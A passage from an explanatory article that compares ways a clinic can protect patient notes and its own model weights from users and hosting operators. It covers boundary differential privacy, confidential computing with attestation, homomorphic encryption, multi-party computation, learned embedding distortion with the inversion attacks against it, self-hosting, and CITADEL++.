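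This criticism is partly unfair, because Zheng and colleagues' program stores its answers and would return the same one each time a query is repeated. The 2023 survey *Recent Advances of Differential Privacy in Centralized Deep Learning* describes the attack as defeating boundary DP when answers are not stored.

Storage does not help when every query is different. *Exploring Connections Between Active Learning and Model Extraction* (2018) cites a method that can learn a linear yes-or-no model even if every answer may be wrong, as long as the chance of error stays below some limit under one half. If that chance is at most ρ, the number of queries grows with 1/(1 − 2ρ)². At ε = 0.01, the boundary program gives the wrong answer at most 46.5% of the time, which makes the factor about 200. An attacker would need far more queries but could still find the boundary, although Zheng and colleagues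 had claimed that no number of queries would be enough.

Xian and colleagues compared the defense's effect on honest customers with its effect on an attacker. Suppose 10% of queries fall in the zone and the service answers those at random. Honest customers then get a wrong answer 5% of the time. Under the paper's assumptions, an attacker's copy is also wrong about 5% of the time, so the defense harms the owner's customers as much as the attacker.

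Yan and colleagues proposed adding more noise as a user's queries reveal more about the model. With this method, attackers' copies of the model were 50% to 60% accurate, while the protected service was about 84% to 96% accurate, depending on ε. They acknowledge that the method mainly slows the attack.

### Why it cannot stop an operator that holds the weights

Boundary DP was designed to protect a model from the customers who query it. It adds noise after the model computes its true answer, so the operator hosting the model has both that answer and the weights. If the clinic pays an operator to host its emergency model with this defense, the model becomes harder for end users to copy, but the operator can still copy the weight file.

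If the clinic instead added noise to the weights before uploading them, the operator would not see the original weights but would still have a full copy of the noised model that answers the doctors' questions. A model accurate enough for the doctors would also be accurate enough for a competitor. The clinic cannot disguise the weights as Preempt disguises a patient's name, because the operator needs a working set of weights to run the model.

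## Protections aimed at the operator itself

The operator needs working weights to run a model but does not need to read them. Confidential computing keeps weights, prompts and training data encrypted everywhere except inside a processor whose contents the operator cannot read. Other protections let the operator compute on encrypted or distorted data, or remove the need for an operator.

### How confidential computing works

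Some processors can run a program in a trusted execution environment (TEE), a protected area whose memory the hardware encrypts. The machine's operating system cannot read that memory, and the hardware switches off the debugging tools that could expose it. Recent Nvidia GPUs, the chips that run most language models, have a similar mode.

The clinic cannot inspect the operator's machine, so it needs evidence that the expected program is running in a TEE. Remote attestation supplies it. Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe a version in which a prompt travels like this:

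1. The hardware calculates a fingerprint of the program, the operating system and the start-up code.
2. The program creates an encryption key inside the TEE. The hardware puts the public half of the key and the fingerprints in a document and signs it.
3. The clinic's software checks the signature and compares the fingerprints with those it expects.
4. It encrypts the note with the public key, so that only the program inside the TEE can decrypt it.
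5. The program runs the model and encrypts the reply for the clinic.

A matching fingerprint identifies the running program but doesn't show that it is safe. Pattern Labs and Anthropic therefore want everyone involved to be able to read the source code. They also recommend a build process that gives the same result every time, so the clinic can compile the code itself and compare fingerprints.

### Separate routes for prompts and weights

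If the clinic brings its own model, it encrypts the weight file before uploading it and leaves the decryption key with a key management service. The program in the TEE sends its signed document to this service, which checks the document and returns the key in a form that only that TEE can decrypt.

Whoever controls the key service can potentially read the weights. The operator's own key service is the easiest to use, but the operator could then bypass the access rules. An attacker who took over the clinic's administrator account could edit those rules. The clinic can instead run the service on its own machine, which it must then secure, or inside the TEE, so that the key never leaves protected memory. Pattern Labs and Anthropic say running it inside the TEE is effectively required for models whose theft would be most dangerous.

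If the operator's web server decrypts each prompt before passing it to the TEE, the operator can read every note even though it cannot read the model's weights. To prevent this, the clinic needs its prompts to be encrypted on its own machines and decrypted only inside the TEE.

Even then, the operator sees when each request arrives and how long it is. *From Models to Services* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 120 studies of security in AI services, cites an attack that reads encrypted replies from the lengths of the network packets. This can work because many services send a reply a piece at a time, so each packet's length reveals roughly how long the next word is. Other attacks infer customers' prompts from response times, since a service answers faster when it can reuse work from an earlier prompt with the same beginning.

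### Confidential computing as a product

According to Zhou and colleagues, the hardware adds less than 7% to the time most language model requests take on one generation of Nvidia GPUs, and close to nothing for large models and long texts.

Cohere, a Canadian AI company, added confidential computing to its Model Vault service on 16 September 2026, at no extra charge. Model Vault runs Cohere's models on a deployment reserved for one customer. *Cohere's Model Vault now encrypts AI inference* (Kerner, 2026) reports that the service combines protected Intel or AMD processors with Nvidia GPUs, and that data stays encrypted between the customer and the protected hardware. Cohere says that neither it nor the cloud provider can read customers' data. It plans to publish its model-serving software so that outside auditors can check that the software does not log or leak anything.

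Cohere also says that every answer comes with an attestation report, but Kerner found it unclear whether the check takes place for each request or only when the machine starts. The clinic would learn less about the machine's state weeks later if the check ran only at start-up. The weights in Model Vault belong to Cohere, so the service would protect the clinic's prompts but not a model the clinic owned.

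A customer cannot add cryptographic or hardware defenses against a dishonest provider to a service that lacks them. Zhou and colleagues examined ten such defenses, and all needed the provider's cooperation. Customers can, however, add noise to a prompt before upload without that cooperation.

### How the hardware has failed

Researchers with physical access to servers have defeated this kind of hardware. AMD and Intel replied to one such attack that physical attacks are outside the scope of their protections (The Hacker News, 2025). This matters to the clinic because the operator has physical access to its own servers.

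Some attacks need only control of the machine's software. The Hacker News' *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (2026) describes two that expose data in virtual machines on AMD's protected hardware. One of them also lets the attacker forge attestation reports, which would defeat the check in step 3.

Attestation has a weakness because it identifies the software but not the machine. SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) reports on research led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden, showing that an attacker can let the customer verify a genuine server and then silently redirect the connection to a compromised one. The researchers tested seven ways of tying the attestation to the connection, and none prevented this. Affected systems include the one Meta uses to process WhatsApp messages with AI.

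Confidential computing still makes it much harder for an operator to read the clinic's notes. A curious employee with the right permissions can no longer just read a note from memory. The operator has to mount a deliberate attack, and chip makers can fix some of the flaws that make such attacks possible. But the clinic now depends on the chip maker, the published code and timely updates, and an undiscovered flaw could expose every note at once. If the clinic had also added noise to its notes, ε would still limit what the operator learned from them.

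### Computing on encrypted data

Homomorphic encryption needs no protected processor because the operator computes on encrypted data without ever decrypting it. Suppose the clinic encrypts the numbers 62 and 5 with a key that only it holds. The operator adds the two encrypted numbers and returns the result, which the clinic decrypts to get 67. The operator can also multiply encrypted numbers.

Running a language model mostly involves additions and multiplications. For other steps, such as turning scores into probabilities, programmers substitute formulas that use only those two operations. Each multiplication uses up some of the encrypted number's capacity for further calculation, so the operator must regularly restore that capacity in a slow step called bootstrapping.

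Fan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *An Open-Source End-to-End FHE Implementation*, built a system that runs an open model with eight billion weights on encrypted prompts. The customer's machine converts the prompt into embeddings and encrypts them. The operator runs the model on the encrypted embeddings using unencrypted weights, then returns an encrypted result. The operator learns the prompt's length but not its content. It can read the weights, so the system doesn't protect a clinic that wants to hide its own model. The security argument also depends on the operator following the procedure.

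The system took 366 seconds to process a prompt of 128 tokens, about half a clinical note, on an Nvidia H100 GPU. Two months later, *TurboFHE* (You, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reported 94.5 seconds for the same prompt length, model and type of GPU, and 25.3 seconds on eight GPUs. Without encryption, the same step takes well under a second.

Those times cover only reading the prompt. For each token of the reply, most systems send an encrypted result to the customer, who decrypts it and chooses the token. Kanpak and Unat (2026), in *Static Bootstrap Placement for Encrypted Language Model Decoding*, kept the whole process on the server, so the customer could stay offline until the text was finished. With GPT-2 small, a tiny model from 2019, reading the prompt took 4,630 seconds and each new token took 544 seconds on one H100. At that rate, a 100-word summary would take about 21 hours.

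Secure multi-party computation divides the work among several computers, none of which sees the data. Suppose the clinic wants to hide a patient's age, 62. It sends the random number 741 to one company and 321 to another. The two add up to 1,062, which leaves 62 after dropping the thousands. Neither company can work out the age from its own number. To multiply the age by 3, each company triples its number and drops the thousands, which gives 223 and 963. The clinic adds these to get 1,186 and drops the thousands again, which leaves 186, or 3 × 62.

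The companies must exchange messages to multiply two hidden numbers, and a language model requires many such multiplications for every token. Older systems took about five minutes per token for a model with seven billion weights. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) also lists the traffic, which reached 285 gigabytes with one early protocol and 60 gigabytes with another.

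The clinic could also hide its model by splitting the weights between the companies in the same way. If the companies share their numbers with each other, they can read everything. The clinic has to trust them not to do this, but that takes less trust than relying completely on one operator.

For now, encrypted computation suits small models and tasks that can wait, so a doctor could not use it to summarise a note during an appointment.

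### Distortion that a model learns

A customer could also send a third party distorted data that is neither encrypted nor differentially private. Protopia AI's Stained Glass Transform distorts the embeddings of a prompt before they leave the customer's machine. Plain Gaussian noise of equal strength on every word lowered a small Llama model's accuracy by 20 percentage points before it hid anything, according to tests in *Learning Obfuscations Of LLM Embedding Sequences* by Roberts, Mylonakis and colleagues (2025).

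Stained Glass Transform instead uses a small model that reads the whole prompt and chooses how far to shift each word's embedding and how much noise to add. Its designers train it towards two goals. The large model should give nearly the same predictions for the distorted prompt as for the original, and the distorted prompt should carry as little information about the original as possible. They measure that information as mutual information:

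MI(X; X̃) = h(X̃) − h(X̃ | X)

Here X is the original, X̃ is the distorted version, and h measures uncertainty. Mutual information is how much seeing either X or X̃ reduces uncertainty about the other, averaged over all possible inputs.

A program can leak little information on average and still expose one patient completely. Suppose the clinic sends one of its 10,000 notes, and the operator considers them all equally likely. Identifying the note takes about 13.3 bits of information. A program that sends one particular note unchanged and replaces any other with a blank page reveals only about 0.0015 bits on average, but it gives the patient in that one note no protection. No finite ε describes this program, because that patient's note can produce an output that no other note could. A small ε guarantees a small average leak, but the converse is false.

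Roberts and colleagues used a known theorem to convert mutual information into a limit on an attacker's chance of success. For Llama 3.3 with 70 billion weights, the limit was 3.5% for guessing a single number in a word's embedding. That model uses 8,192 numbers for each word piece, and small leaks from thousands of numbers can add up, so the theorem gives no useful limit for a whole word or a note.

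The measured results were better than the theory guarantees. The distortion lowered the 70-billion-parameter model's average benchmark score by only 0.38 percentage points. An attacker who replaced each distorted embedding with the nearest real word failed 98% of the time. On a smaller model and a collection of texts containing personal data, a similar attack failed 87% of the time, but the proportion of personal data in the recovered text was still 47% of that in the original.

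A failed attack can be misleading evidence of privacy. The nearest-word attack failed 99.98% of the time against one version that Roberts and colleagues trained for comparison. But the distortion had pushed most embeddings directly away from their originals, so an attacker who picked the farthest word instead was right about 97% of the time.

The method also takes a lot of compute to set up. Each language model needs its own distorting model, and training one for a large language model took up to two days on as many as 512 GPUs. Like other methods that send embeddings, the method does not work through the ordinary APIs of closed models.

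### Earlier distortions that attackers undid

Researchers have broken similar schemes before, including InstaHide, a 2020 method for training on private images. It blended each image with several others and randomly flipped the signs of the resulting pixel values. Within months, a team led by Nicholas Carlini recovered recognisable versions of the private images from a challenge set by InstaHide's designers. InstaHide had no DP guarantee, so there was no proven limit on what a better attack could recover.

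Sending a language model's internal numbers instead of words does not hide the words either. *Hidden No More* (2025) showed that an attacker who obtains an open model's hidden states, the numbers passed from one layer to the next, can reconstruct the prompt almost perfectly. *Your Inference Request Will Become a Black Box* (2026) describes a related attack, which works because the numbers fall into distinct clusters based on the word that produced them.

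The newest attacks also learn from the victim's own distorted data. *DeepInvert* (Huang, Hong and Wei, 2026) attacked nine defenses that distort text or embeddings. Against ObfusLM, one of the strongest, it recovered 73.5% of the tokens in film reviews, while the best earlier attack recovered 26.2%. In another test, on medical questions, it recovered 80% of all tokens and 77% of the sensitive ones. One restored text correctly described a 32-year-old woman in an emergency department who was taking fluoxetine, an antidepressant.

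Huang and colleagues found that methods which kept enough of the text for a model to write good answers also kept enough for an attacker to restore it. On simpler tasks, such as sorting sentences into categories, some DP-based defenses remained useful while limiting recovery of the text. The study did not test Stained Glass Transform, so its results do not show that it fails.

### An open model on the developer's own machines

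The clinic can remove the operator by downloading an open model and running it on its own hardware. No outside company then receives its notes, prompts or weights, or sees how many questions the doctors ask. The clinic still has to trust its staff and keep intruders out. The weights cannot send anything over the internet by themselves, but the software that runs them could, so the clinic should restrict that software's network access.

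Some large companies have done this. Kerner cites reports from September 2026 that Nvidia had moved sensitive work to its own models after Anthropic changed its retention policy.

The clinic's main expenses are hardware and skilled staff, and the answers are sometimes weaker. A model with 70 billion weights takes up 140 gigabytes at two bytes per weight, so it needs at least two GPUs with 80 gigabytes of memory each. Unlike a customer who pays per question, the clinic also pays when nobody is using the machine. At the 69 cents an hour that Hanke and colleagues assumed for a rented processor, keeping one running all month costs about $500, however many questions the doctors ask.

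### Why a finished model still needs DP

Suppose the clinic fine-tunes an open model on its original notes, on its own machines, and then gives the model to three other hospitals. Nobody else has seen the notes, but the model may repeat passages from them, as it could if it had been trained on protected hardware. The clinic therefore needs to train with DP-SGD or add noise to the notes before training.

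CITADEL++ (Chen, Dethise and colleagues, 2024, *Protecting Confidentiality, Privacy and Integrity in Collaborative Learning*) combines the two protections. It is designed for organisations that want to train a model together without trusting one another. For example, several clinics might supply patient notes while a drug company supplies a model and training code that it wants to keep secret.

Each organisation encrypts its files, uploads them to ordinary cloud storage, and gives the keys to a program in a TEE after checking its attestation. That program releases the keys only to other TEEs that run the agreed software, then discards them. The drug company therefore cannot start another training run on the same notes unless the clinics supply their keys again.

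In each training step, a separate TEE for each clinic calculates a gradient from that clinic's notes, with each note's contribution clipped as in DP-SGD. Another TEE sends each clinic's TEE a random mask, a set of numbers to add to the gradient. The masks add up to exactly the noise that DP-SGD requires. Suppose two clinics have gradients of 0.4 and 0.3 for some weight, and receive masks of 812.0 and −811.3. They send 812.4 and −811.0, which separately reveal almost nothing about the gradients. The sum is 1.4, the true total of 0.7 plus noise of 0.7. Even if the drug company conspires with every clinic but one, the full noise still protects the remaining clinic's patients.

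The clinics cannot read the drug company's secret code, so the code might copy their notes without their knowledge. CITADEL++ runs it in a sandbox with no internet access and restarts it from a clean state at every step, so it cannot store notes and leak them later. The system stops training once the agreed privacy budget is used up.

Chen and colleagues tested CITADEL++ on three small models. At the same batch size, the compartment slowed training by 3.6% for the largest, a 12-layer language model from 2019, and by 44% for the smallest. On GPUs, CITADEL++ was up to 113 times as fast as a system based on encrypted computation.

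The design does not cover attacks on the hardware. Its guarantee applies to each data item, so each clinic would still have to group a patient's notes into one item. The drug company can still learn the clinics' shared habits from the finished model.

### Which protection covers what

The table shows what each method hides from the operator. The DP guarantees for noised inputs and CITADEL++ also hold against anyone who later receives the trained model. The other methods protect the data only during processing, whether by the operator or on the developer's own premises.

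| Protection | One patient's record | Facts shared by many records | Prompts | Developer's own weights | Traffic patterns | Whom or what the developer must trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DP noise on the inputs | Yes, up to ε | No | Only if noised too | No | No | Its own noising program |
| Confidential computing | Yes | Yes | Yes, if encrypted into the TEE | Yes, if the operator has no access to the key | No | The chip maker and the attested code |
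| Homomorphic encryption | Yes | Yes | Yes | No, in the systems above | No | The encryption, and the operator to compute correctly |
| Multi-party computation | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, if split between the companies | No | The companies not to cooperate |
| Learned distortion | Partly, with no worst-case limit | No guarantee | Partly | No | No | That no better attack appears |
| Open model on the developer's own machines | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Its own staff, software and security |
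| CITADEL++ (training only) | Yes | Yes, until it shares the model | Not covered | Yes, during training | No | The chip maker and the attested code |
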